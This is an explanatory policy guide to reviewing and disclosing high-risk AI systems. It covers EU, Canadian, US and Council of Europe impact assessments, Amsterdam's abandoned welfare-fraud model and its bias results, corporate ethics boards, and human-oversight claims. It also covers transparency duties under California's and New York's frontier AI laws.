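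The record should include the objections of anyone who disagreed, in their own words, and the reply. If the applicants' representative predicts that parents will suffer and the reviewers approve the model anyway, the next review can check who was right. The record should also set a date for that review and list events that would bring it forward, such as a new version of the model. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires scheduled updates as well as updates when a system's function or scope changes.

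### The main forms of impact assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty applies to public bodies and to private entities that provide public services, for every Annex III use except critical infrastructure. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to judge creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. The welfare office will have to carry out an assessment once the rules for Annex III uses start to apply on 2 December 2027. An ordinary private employer that uses a hiring model will not need one, although the Act treats hiring as high-risk.

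The deployer must describe the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, the groups likely to be affected and the specific risks to them. It must also describe its oversight and what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. It sends a completed template to the supervising authority but, as the text from Osborne Clarke shows, does not have to wait for approval. The deployer does not have to say whether it needs the system, and Article 27 does not require it to consult anyone. A deployer could describe serious risks accurately and still use the system. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, objects to the duty's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards.

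The GDPR already requires a data protection impact assessment when an organisation's use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk, so the welfare office needs one, and so would most employers with a hiring model. The organisation must seek advice from its data protection officer, if it has one, and, where appropriate, the views of the people concerned. If a high risk remains despite its safeguards, it must consult the data protection authority before it starts, and the authority can prohibit the plan. But the organisation judges whether the remaining risk is high, so it won't consult the authority if it underestimates that risk.

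The amended AI Act lets deployers reuse relevant parts of this assessment in the one Article 27 requires. The EDPB's template would help them do so, since it covers alternatives and consultation, which Article 27 leaves out. Public consultation on the template closed on 9 June 2026, and Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB Publish Template DPIA* (2026) reports that the EDPB is reviewing the comments before adopting a final version. Organisations may still use another format.

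Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment sets stricter safeguards for systems with more serious effects. It covers federal systems that make or support administrative decisions, and the Government of Canada's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* gives eligibility for benefits and opening an investigation into someone's conduct as examples. A questionnaire score places each system on one of four impact levels, from brief and reversible to permanent. Peer review is required from level 2, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. At levels 3 and 4, a person must make the final decision. The head of the department must approve a level 3 system, and the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, must approve a level 4 system.

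The government amended these rules in June 2025 to strengthen testing and make senior officials more accountable. Their main weakness is that the department scores its own project. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) makes the senior official in charge of the programme responsible for the assessment. That official's answers therefore determine how strictly others will examine the system, and a project that scores level 1 needs no peer review.

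In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 for US federal agencies. It classes AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet minimum practices for such systems, including testing before use and an impact assessment with an independent review inside the agency. They must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet these practices, unless the agency's chief AI officer waives a requirement in writing. The waiver is a weak point because the same officer is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency.

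The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted HUDERIA in November 2024. This method assesses risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It begins by analysing the context, which can show that a system needs no full assessment or that it should not be built. It then involves engaging with affected people, assessing how severe and reversible the harms are, and planning how to reduce them. HUDERIA emphasises consultation more than Article 27 does, but it is guidance that organisations have to use only if national law requires it.

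The table compares these forms with Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which covers research proposals.

| Form | Who must do it | Who examines the project | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (EU) | Public bodies, private providers of public services, lenders, life and health insurers | The deployer | Nothing in Article 27 itself |
| Data protection impact assessment (EU) | Organisations whose data use is likely to put people at high risk | The organisation, with its data protection officer's advice | The data protection authority, if a high risk remains |
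| Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Canada) | Federal departments | The department, plus a peer reviewer from level 2 | Refusal of approval at levels 3 and 4 |
| Assessment under M-25-21 (US) | Federal agencies with high-impact AI | The agency, including staff who did not develop the system | Failure to meet the minimum practices, unless waived |
| HUDERIA (Council of Europe) | Nobody, unless national law requires it | Whoever adopts the method | Whatever power the adopter gives it |
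| Ethics and Society Review (Stanford) | Applicants for certain research grants | A panel of academics from several fields | The university withholds the grant |

### Why research ethics boards miss most systems

Universities and hospitals already have research ethics boards that can refuse a project. These boards grew out of scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, and their rules protect the people who take part in research. US federal rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to general knowledge. A welfare office that buys a model to process applications isn't doing research under this definition, so its plan never reaches a board. The rules also exempt many federal research studies of public benefit programmes.

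Boards can also miss harm in the projects they do review. Under US rules, they should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy. A researcher who trains a fraud model on old files with the names removed may need no review, because the study legally has no human subjects. The thousands of applicants later checked with the model are not subjects of the study either.

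Stanford requires applicants for certain grants to describe the risks their research poses to society and how they will reduce them, and it releases the money only after a panel has finished its review. Bernstein and colleagues reported in 2021 that the panel had examined 41 proposals in its first year, and that 58% of the researchers they surveyed felt it had influenced their project's design. Researchers who depend on the grant have some reason to speak well of the process, and the figure doesn't show whether the changes prevented any harm. But the panel can hold back funding before the work begins, which reviewers in most impact assessments can't do.

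### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam carried out an unusually thorough review of a system much like the invented office's model. The city had a strong reason to be careful, because a national algorithm for childcare benefits had contributed to false fraud accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the Pulitzer Center's copy of an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, follows the project from its start in 2019.

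Smart Check was meant to replace caseworkers' first review of welfare applications and pick out those that needed investigation. More than half of the city's investigations found no wrongdoing, so officials wanted to investigate fewer applications and find problems in a higher share of them. They expected to save €2.4 million a year and to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. The team chose a type of model whose calculations people can inspect. It calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age.

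The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* lists the assessments the city completed, including a data protection impact assessment and a human rights assessment. The city also consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, all of whom approved the project. City staff first presented the plan to the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, in autumn 2021. In March 2022 the committee advised the city to stop, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that analysing everyone's data to find them was disproportionate. The team removed age and some other variables in response to the committee's criticism, but continued the project.

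Two months later the team ran its first bias test. Investigators re-examined applications that the model had flagged, and the applicants faced no consequences. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for four measures of fairness.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
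| Share of all applicants it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share it flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of the measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last, since a flag against a Dutch applicant was more often wrong. No adjustment could have removed all these differences. The two middle rows count the same wrongly flagged people but divide by different totals. If one group has a smaller share of applicants with nothing to investigate, making the groups equal in one row makes them unequal in the other.

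Amsterdam measured fairness by the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The system was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The team also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

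To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants who had needed investigation, it gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less. Among those who had not, it did the reverse. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. But the correction widened the gap between parents and other applicants, and men remained more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that bias could persist in groups defined by more than one trait, such as migrant women, where it would be hard to detect.

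In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model flagged more people than the old process had and was hardly better at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

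Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was probably too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The model had therefore learned from a population with far more problems than the real one. Raising the threshold would have been easy, but Lighthouse Reports finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

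In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city council agreed in April 2024 to end development. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate.

### What decided the outcome in Amsterdam

The city gives a more favourable account of the pilot on openresearch.amsterdam, a research platform where it describes its projects. It reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, that there were fewer wrong flags, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports worked from totals that the city calculated for it, because privacy law prevented it from seeing individual records, and the city could not reproduce all of its own earlier figures. The claims about performance are hard to reconcile, but the small size of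 the pilot helps explain the disagreement about bias.

If 1,600 applicants included equal numbers of men and women and the model wrongly flagged 160 of them, a 22% difference would mean that 88 of those flagged were women and 72 were men. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five, and a pilot would need about 7,000 applications to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The gap by nationality may have been clearer, but reviewers who make approval depend on equal treatment have to check beforehand that their test is large enough to reveal unequal treatment.

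Amsterdam stopped despite this uncertainty because the city had to show that the model did not discriminate. Groot Wassink ended the project because the city could not be certain that the model met this condition. If the burden had been on critics to prove discrimination, the same figures would have been a reason to continue, and the project manager did want another 12 months of testing. The city also had a politician who would have to defend the result in public, and he told the council that he would have found a biased pilot very difficult to justify.

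The formal approvals were a poor guide to how the model would behave. Three expert bodies supported the model before the pilot, but the problems that ended the pilot appeared only when the city used the model on new applicants. The city could perhaps have found these problems at less risk to the public by testing the corrected model on new applications without consequences for applicants, as it had in its earlier test.

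Consultation changed the model but not the decision to build it. The Participation Council's main objection was that screening everyone was out of proportion to the problem, and removing age from the model did not address that. The council sent its letter 20 months before the city stopped the project. The project manager doubted that the council would have accepted the idea in any form. That may be true, and a consulted group need not have a veto. But elected councillors could have decided at the start whether screening everyone was proportionate. They learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin, and one of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that they were being informed, not asked.

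The review was weakest on what would happen after a refusal. The city returned to a process that its own tests had found biased, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on bias among caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, found this hard to accept because much of de Zwart's criticism also applied to the caseworkers. An office that refuses a model should therefore also decide how it will deal with errors made by the people who do the work instead. The Participation Council can no longer press Amsterdam on this, because it ceased to exist in 2024.

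### Ethics boards in companies

Companies sometimes appoint outsiders to advise them on ethics, but usually don't give them the power to stop a product. On 26 March 2019 Google announced an external council of eight people to consider issues such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met. The dispute was about the council's members, but Google had never said what would happen if it opposed a product.

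Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons and police body cameras, had a board with a better record. In 2019 the board advised against face recognition on body cameras, and the company agreed not to sell it. In May 2022 a majority of the board opposed even a limited police trial of drones carrying Tasers. Weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, chief executive Rick Smith publicly proposed such drones for schools. Nine of the 12 board members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

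The board's advice had not restrained Smith, but publicity from the resignations made the plan harder to pursue, a form of influence that a board can use only once. Axon replaced the board with a new advisory council, and in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition. A company that is free to reject advice can stop following it when the technology improves or a competitor enters the market, even if the original objections still hold.

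Internal teams are no more secure. Microsoft cut its ethics and society team in March 2023 while rushing to add AI to its products, although it kept a separate office for responsible AI. OpenAI came closer to binding review in 2024, when it gave a board committee the power to delay a model's release. Directors have legal authority that outside advisers lack, but they also have duties to the company whose product they would be delaying.

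### Whether review is only a checklist

Critics say that organisations use reviews to justify decisions they have already made. De Zwart said this of Amsterdam, which in his view used every tool that experts in responsible AI recommend and still went ahead with a fundamentally bad idea. Hilde Weerts, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that discrimination can only really be established once it has occurred, which limits what any review before deployment can guarantee. Amnesty International and others conclude that governments should not use AI for decisions of this kind at all.

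Yet reviews have stopped projects. The Dutch municipality of Nissewaard used a supplier's algorithm to look for welfare fraud until the research organisation TNO examined it. TNO found that the program gave different results from the same input and that it was hard to check whether the supplier had met requirements such as transparency. Nissewaard then dropped the system, according to a government answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of the Dutch parliament. Unlike the Amsterdam experts who approved a plan, TNO could test a running program, and the inconsistent results it found were hard to dismiss.

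These cases can't show how often review works, because reporters cover cancelled projects but not those that a reviewer improves early or that pass after an hour's discussion of a form. They do suggest that a review is most likely to change a decision when the project team can't dispute the result and the person who receives it is free to say no to the project. Both conditions were met in Nissewaard and Amsterdam, but Article 27 doesn't guarantee them, so a deployer that wants more than a checklist will have to add them itself.

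A welfare office can check whether its ethical review changes decisions by keeping each project team's original proposal and comparing it with what went live. If ten proposals in a row pass without a refusal, a new condition or a changed variable, the reviewers probably see the plans too late or nobody expects them to object, although the project teams may be excellent.

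## What to tell users, affected people and the public about a high-risk system

Suppose the welfare office's ethical review finds that the model wrongly flags 5% of all applicants but 12% of the self-employed. Caseworkers need to know this so they can spend more time on those files, and the supervising authority needs the test results behind both figures. A roofer whose payment is late needs to know that a model flagged her and how to correct the mistake. A councillor first needs to know that the office uses such a model. The AI Act sets separate disclosures for each of them because a single document would be too technical for the roofer and not detailed enough for the authority.

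### What the provider tells the deployer

Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use. According to the amended text from Osborne Clarke, the instructions must state the system's purpose, the accuracy the provider measured and any known circumstances that may lower it. They must also describe the human oversight measures and foreseeable risks, including those from misuse. Where relevant, they explain how to interpret the output and how to store the logs.

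Some of these duties require less than they appear to. The provider has to report performance for particular groups only "when appropriate", so the office might receive the overall error rate of 8% and learn nothing about self-employed applicants. To avoid this, the office can ask for separate rates of wrong "investigate" and wrong "clear" recommendations in each group before it signs the contract. It should also ask whose applications the provider used for the test, since Amsterdam's model behaved differently on new applicants.

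Telling a caseworker which files to doubt and what to look at is more useful than giving a line such as "Accuracy: 92%". For example, the instructions could read, "The model wrongly flags 12% of self-employed applicants, mostly when their income varies by more than half from month to month. Compare at least six months of statements before you agree."

### What the authority can ask to see

Annex IV of the Act lists the contents of the technical documentation, which the provider writes for the authorities. The documentation covers the origin of the training data, what the model is designed to optimise and the trade-offs its designers made. It also includes an assessment of the oversight measures, accuracy for specific groups, and test reports signed and dated by the people responsible. An authority can compare a test report with the figure in the instructions and ask the provider to explain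 any difference.

Small companies may provide this information in a simplified form. The 2026 amendment extended that option to "small mid-caps", which the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million.

The provider must keep the documentation for ten years but does not routinely send it to anyone. For most Annex III uses, including welfare, the provider also assesses its own compliance without an outside body. The first outsider to read the documentation may therefore be an official investigating a complaint, if the country has appointed one. Member states had until August 2025 to name their authorities. A year later, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had notified the Commission of a final contact point, while Luxembourg, Slovenia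 and Spain had named provisional ones.

The provider's file also can't show how the office uses the model, so the office needs to keep its own record of caseloads, overrides and tests to answer an authority's questions about them.

### What an affected person learns

Article 26 does not fix when, where or in what words the office must tell applicants about the system, so an office could try to comply with one sentence deep in its privacy policy. The Act's preamble adds that the notice should mention the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation. On the application form, it could read:

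> We use a computer model to choose which applications to check before we pay. The model is sometimes wrong. A caseworker reads your file before we start a check. If we check your application, you can ask us why.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then get "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

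The European Commission's *Article 86* places the right to an explanation among the AI Act's remedies, and the value of that right depends on whether people can use it to contest a decision. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must make an effective challenge possible. The Austrian Social Ministry notes in its *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

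By that standard, "software selected your application and a member of staff reviewed it" is a poor explanation, because it gives the roofer nothing to dispute. The office could write: "Your form gives a monthly income of €2,100, but your statements show deposits averaging €2,900. The model recommended a check, and a caseworker agreed because no invoice explained the €4,800 deposit in June. If you send us the invoice, we will look again within five working days." The roofer could then find the invoice, or reply that the deposit was a loan from her brother.

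Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes with a system's help, which the GDPR often does not. In *Humanwashing*, a critique of the phrase "human in the loop", Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) expect most systems to fall outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions and fear that people will learn little about these systems. The SCHUFA ruling narrowed this gap, and Article 86 narrows it further.

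It leaves at least one question open. An office could argue that "investigate" is only a step towards a decision, so it owes no explanation until it grants or refuses the benefit. The delay already seriously affects a household that waits several weeks for money, but courts will have to decide whether the office must explain the investigation. Until then, an office can avoid the uncertainty by explaining every investigation on request.

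### What the public can look up

The Act also sets up an EU database of high-risk systems, and most of its contents will be public, according to the European Commission's *Article 71*. Under Article 49, the provider of an Annex III system enters the system's purpose, a short description of its data and logic, and the countries where it is available. The provider must also upload the instructions for use, so anyone will be able to read the accuracy figures and known weaknesses that the provider reports to its customers.

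A public authority must register its own use of a system and add summaries of its fundamental rights and data protection impact assessments. Private deployers have no such duty. A job applicant will be able to see that a hiring model is on sale in their country, but not whether a particular private employer uses it.

Police and migration systems are registered in a restricted section of the EU database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can access. Even there, providers leave out the description of the data and logic and the instructions for use, and the deploying authorities leave out the summaries of their impact assessments. Secrecy is easier to justify for details that would help a suspect avoid detection than for the fact that a border agency uses a system to assess asylum applications. Systems for critical infrastructure are registered nationally rather than in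 the EU database.

The 2026 amendment reduced what providers must register about systems that fall within an Annex III area but that the provider considers harmless enough to be exempt from the high-risk rules, such as software that only assigns applications to officials. The provider must still register the system and name the exemption it relies on, but no longer has to summarise its reasons or list the countries where it offers the system. The European Union justified the change as a way to cut costs, while calling registration itself "crucial" for public accountability. The Commission had originally proposed ending registration for these systems altogether.

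Leaving out a short summary probably saves the provider little work, because it must still write down its full assessment and show it to authorities on request. Outsiders lose more than the provider gains. They will see that a company considers its software a narrow procedural tool but not why, and a local journalist will find it harder to tell whether anyone nearby can buy it.

### An unclear starting date

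The amendment postponed the part of the Act that contains Articles 13 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. It did not change the starting dates of Articles 49, 71 or 86, which are in other parts. The Austrian Social Ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), written before the amendment, gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the right to an explanation (Article 86). The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* describes confusion about the database, because registration appeared to have moved to late 2027 but the date of Article 49, which requires it, had not changed.

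On a literal reading, the duty to register and the right to an explanation have both applied since August 2026. The opposing argument is that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so no system is legally high-risk until December 2027 and neither the duty nor the right applies before then. The second reading fits the purpose of the delay better, but a person who asks for an explanation today has an arguable case.

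The exemption for older systems adds to the uncertainty because its wording covers the whole Act, not just the duties of providers. A job applicant rejected with the help of a 2026 hiring model that the employer has not changed may therefore never gain the right in Article 86. Applicants for public benefits should gain it by August 2030.

The GDPR already gives some protection. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people subject to an automated decision can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a mathematical formula alone is not enough.

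### Registers already in operation

The UK's register of algorithmic tools gives some idea of how complete the EU database might be. Public bodies use a template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, to describe a tool, its data and the role of staff. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that the register held only 33 records in January 2025.

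Canada publishes the completed questionnaires from its Algorithmic Impact Assessment. In the spring of 2024, fewer than 20 were online, although Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University in Ontario, had found about 300 uses of AI in the federal government. The government replied that its directive does not cover every use. In November 2025 it opened a broader register, which lists more than 400 systems but contains much less information about each than an impact assessment does.

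The Dutch Algorithm Register opened in December 2022 and had several hundred entries within two years. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about their AI, and they reported 433 systems. Only about 5% were in the register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems in use.

Many of the missing systems are probably minor, such as tools that transcribe meetings. But the Canadian and Dutch gaps were found only because someone made a separate count, so the lack of an entry for a welfare office doesn't show that the office uses no AI. The EU database should be more complete for high-risk systems, because public authorities aren't allowed to use one that its provider hasn't registered. But that rule won't catch a provider who wrongly decides that its system is exempt.

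### Colorado and South Korea

Colorado passed the first broad US state law on high-risk AI in 2024. As passed, the law required companies to tell people before using such a system to make an important decision about them. If the decision was unfavourable, the company had to give the main reasons for it and let the person correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where feasible. Companies also had to describe on their websites the types of high-risk system they used, which the EU does not require of private deployers.

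Legislators postponed the start of Colorado's 2024 law from February to 30 June 2026. A narrower replacement, centred on notice and explanation, was under discussion in 2026, so the requirements may change. A company that operates in Colorado should check the current statute before relying on any summary of the 2024 version.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, in fields such as medicine, hiring and lending, must tell users about it in advance. They must also be able to explain its results and main criteria as far as technically feasible. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised at least a year without fines.

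The law's main weakness for this purpose is that it may not count the people affected by a system as users. If a hospital buys a diagnostic system, the notice may go to the hospital and not the patient. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act avoids this problem by requiring deployers to inform the people the decisions concern.

### What "a human in the loop" conceals

Many organisations describe their safeguards as "a human in the loop". Wilson and colleagues call the misleading use of such language "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. It makes a system look as good as possible by mentioning a person, without disclosing what that person can do or whether their involvement helps.

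The phrase "in the loop" has been traced to engineering, where it had a precise meaning. In a remotely controlled robot, sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions to the motors, and the sensors register the result. A human operator can be part of this circuit. A decision about a benefit has no such circuit, because information arrives from many sources and the result does not normally return to those sources. In everyday speech, someone "in the loop" is merely kept informed. A reader may therefore imagine an operator controlling the system when the organisation means an employee who receives a copy of the decision.

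The law can encourage companies to be vague about human oversight. Wilson and colleagues give the example of the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, which excluded systems in which a human played a role. This gave companies a reason to say that a human was involved without giving further detail.

*Humanwashing* would drop the loop metaphor for decision systems, including "on the loop". That seems too strict, since Baum and Laux's distinction tells readers what happens if the person does nothing. But an applicant would more easily understand "No letter goes out until a caseworker signs it" or "Letters go out overnight unless a supervisor stops them." The paper makes a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how often organisations mislead people in this way.

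In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a review by researchers in psychology, philosophy and law, reports that people feel more comfortable with AI decisions when a human takes part. They assume that the person will notice individual circumstances, explain the result, listen to objections and take responsibility. Even a purely symbolic role can make a process feel more familiar. According to the review, the evidence that oversight reduces risk is much weaker, so telling people that a human is involved can reassure them more than the oversight protects them.

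Human involvement may make an automated process more acceptable without making it as trusted as a wholly human one. In a 2024 study by Reis, Reis and Kunde, people rated identical medical advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they believed a doctor had used AI than when they believed a doctor had written it alone.

False reassurance can do practical harm. An applicant who believes that an experienced caseworker has studied her file may accept a wrong result that she would have contested if she had thought a machine alone produced it. The office then never receives a complaint that might have revealed the error. In-Mind makes a similar point about patients, who will overestimate their chance of contesting an AI's diagnosis when their doctor has no authority to change it.

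### How to state an oversight claim truthfully

"A human reviews every decision" is true of an office whose caseworkers spend 12 minutes on a file and catch half the errors. It is equally true of one whose caseworkers click "approve" after 20 seconds and catch almost none. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the human is supposed to have and what evidence supports it. An office can answer both questions in a few sentences:

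> Four caseworkers read all 2,000 "investigate" recommendations last year, spending an average of 12 minutes on each. They changed 325 of them. An independent reviewer found that 75 of those changes were wrong. We also placed 60 known errors among their files, and they caught 30.

The number of reviewers and the time per file show whether careful reading was possible. The override rate, here about 16%, shows that caseworkers sometimes disagree with the model, but not whether they are right to. The reviewer's finding and the results from the seeded errors are needed to judge that. Leaving out any of these figures can mislead. For example, an office that reported only the 325 changes would seem vigilant even if most of those changes had made the result worse.

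The statement must also include the decisions that nobody reads. If caseworkers check only a 5% sample of the 8,000 "clear" recommendations, the other 7,600 take effect unread, so it would be false to say that a person reviews every decision.

An office that publishes a catch rate of 50% may look less safe than a competitor that only promises human review, even though the first office has better evidence. The EU database will not correct this, since it has no fields for deployers to report override rates or test results. A city council or ministry could correct it by requiring the same figures from every office it funds.

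### A model disclosure for the welfare office

The disclosure below fits on about one page. The right-hand column, which is not part of the disclosure, marks the lines that someone could check without access to the office's files.

| Subject | What the office publishes | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| System | Name, version and supplier of the model, and the date we started using it | Yes, against the EU database once the entry exists |
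| Purpose | It recommends which applications to investigate before payment. It cannot refuse a benefit. | Partly, from applicants' letters |
| Data | Application form, tax register and six months of bank statements. It does not use nationality, language or postcode. | Partly. Applicants can request their own data, but only tests show what affects the result. |
| Scale | 10,000 applications last year, of which the model flagged 2,000 | Partly, against the office's annual statistics |
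| Accuracy | Wrong in about 8% of cases (likely range 6% to 10%), from a random sample of 500 files | No |
| Unequal errors | It wrongly flags 5% of all applicants and 12% of the self-employed. | No |
| Human review | Four caseworkers read every "investigate" file before a letter goes out, and 5% of "clear" files before payment. Nobody reads the other 7,600. | Partly, by asking staff or their union |
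| Time | 12 minutes per file on average, from the software's time stamps | No |
| Overrides | Caseworkers changed 325 of 2,000 "investigate" recommendations. An independent reviewer judged 75 of these changes wrong. | No |
| Seeded errors | Caseworkers caught 30 of 60 (likely range 37% to 63%). | No |
| Remaining harm | We estimate that 270 applicants a year still face a needless investigation (likely range 200 to 330). | Only the arithmetic |
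| Ethical review | Date, decision, conditions and objections, with a link to the summary | Yes, that it exists and what it contains |
| Your rights | Ask why we are investigating you and we will answer in writing within ten working days. You can speak to a caseworker who can change the result. | Yes, by making a request |
| Not yet known | We have not measured error rates for applicants who speak another language at home. | No, but it tells others what to test |

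The estimate of remaining harm combines the 250 wrong flags that caseworkers miss with about 20 applicants whom they wrongly move from "clear" to "investigate" in the sample. Its range reflects only the uncertainty in the catch rate. This may be the most useful line in the disclosure for the public, because it shows how many people are harmed even when all the safeguards work as planned.

Most of the lines that an outsider can check are about paperwork and procedure, and readers have to trust the office on the lines about errors. The office can make some of those checkable without opening applicants' files to the public. It could let a benefits advice centre choose the seeded errors and keep the answers until the test is over. It could also publish its sampling method before drawing the 500 files, so that it can't quietly discard an unfavourable sample.

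## What to publish before releasing a general-purpose model

The welfare office can publish an error rate because its model does one job. A general-purpose model can do thousands, from translating letters to writing software, and its developer doesn't know which of them customers will want. No single figure describes how well it works. Developers and lawmakers have therefore focused on severe risks, meaning the worst harm someone could do with the model, or the model might do if people lost control of it.

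Developers publish most of this information in two documents. In a safety framework, a developer sets rules for assessing and limiting severe risks, such as adding safeguards if a model scores above a threshold on a test. In a system card, also called a model card, the developer describes how it tested a particular model and what it found. Readers need both because a developer can report in a card that its model stayed below a threshold, but they need a framework published before testing to see whether it chose that threshold before it knew the score.

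### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, calls it the first US law on the safety of frontier AI. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

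The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. In that incident, the model must provide expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. The definition excludes harms such as wrongly flagging benefit applicants, however many people are affected.

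Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies when a model may cross one, how it uses outside testers, and how it manages risks from models that its own staff use. The state does not set the thresholds, and a company may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

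A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers must report little more than the release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside testing and the other steps they took under their framework. They can put all of this in a system card.

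Because the law requires only summaries, a developer could write that it had tested for biological risk, that the model stayed below the threshold and that outside experts had taken part, without giving readers any way to check. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. This ban is useful, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to prefer vague statements to precise ones. The attorney general can seek penalties only from large developers, up to $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest of them.

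A developer must publish a transparency report when it makes a model available to others. It doesn't have to tell the public about a model that only its own employees use. However, large developers must send California's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

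New York's version takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's thresholds and requires nearly the same transparency report. A company's framework must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, while California's law requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it. Large developers must also file a statement of their names, addresses, owners and contacts, which includes nothing about their models. It may matter more that New York's new supervisory office can add publication duties by regulation, so it could require confidence intervals or test conditions without a new law.

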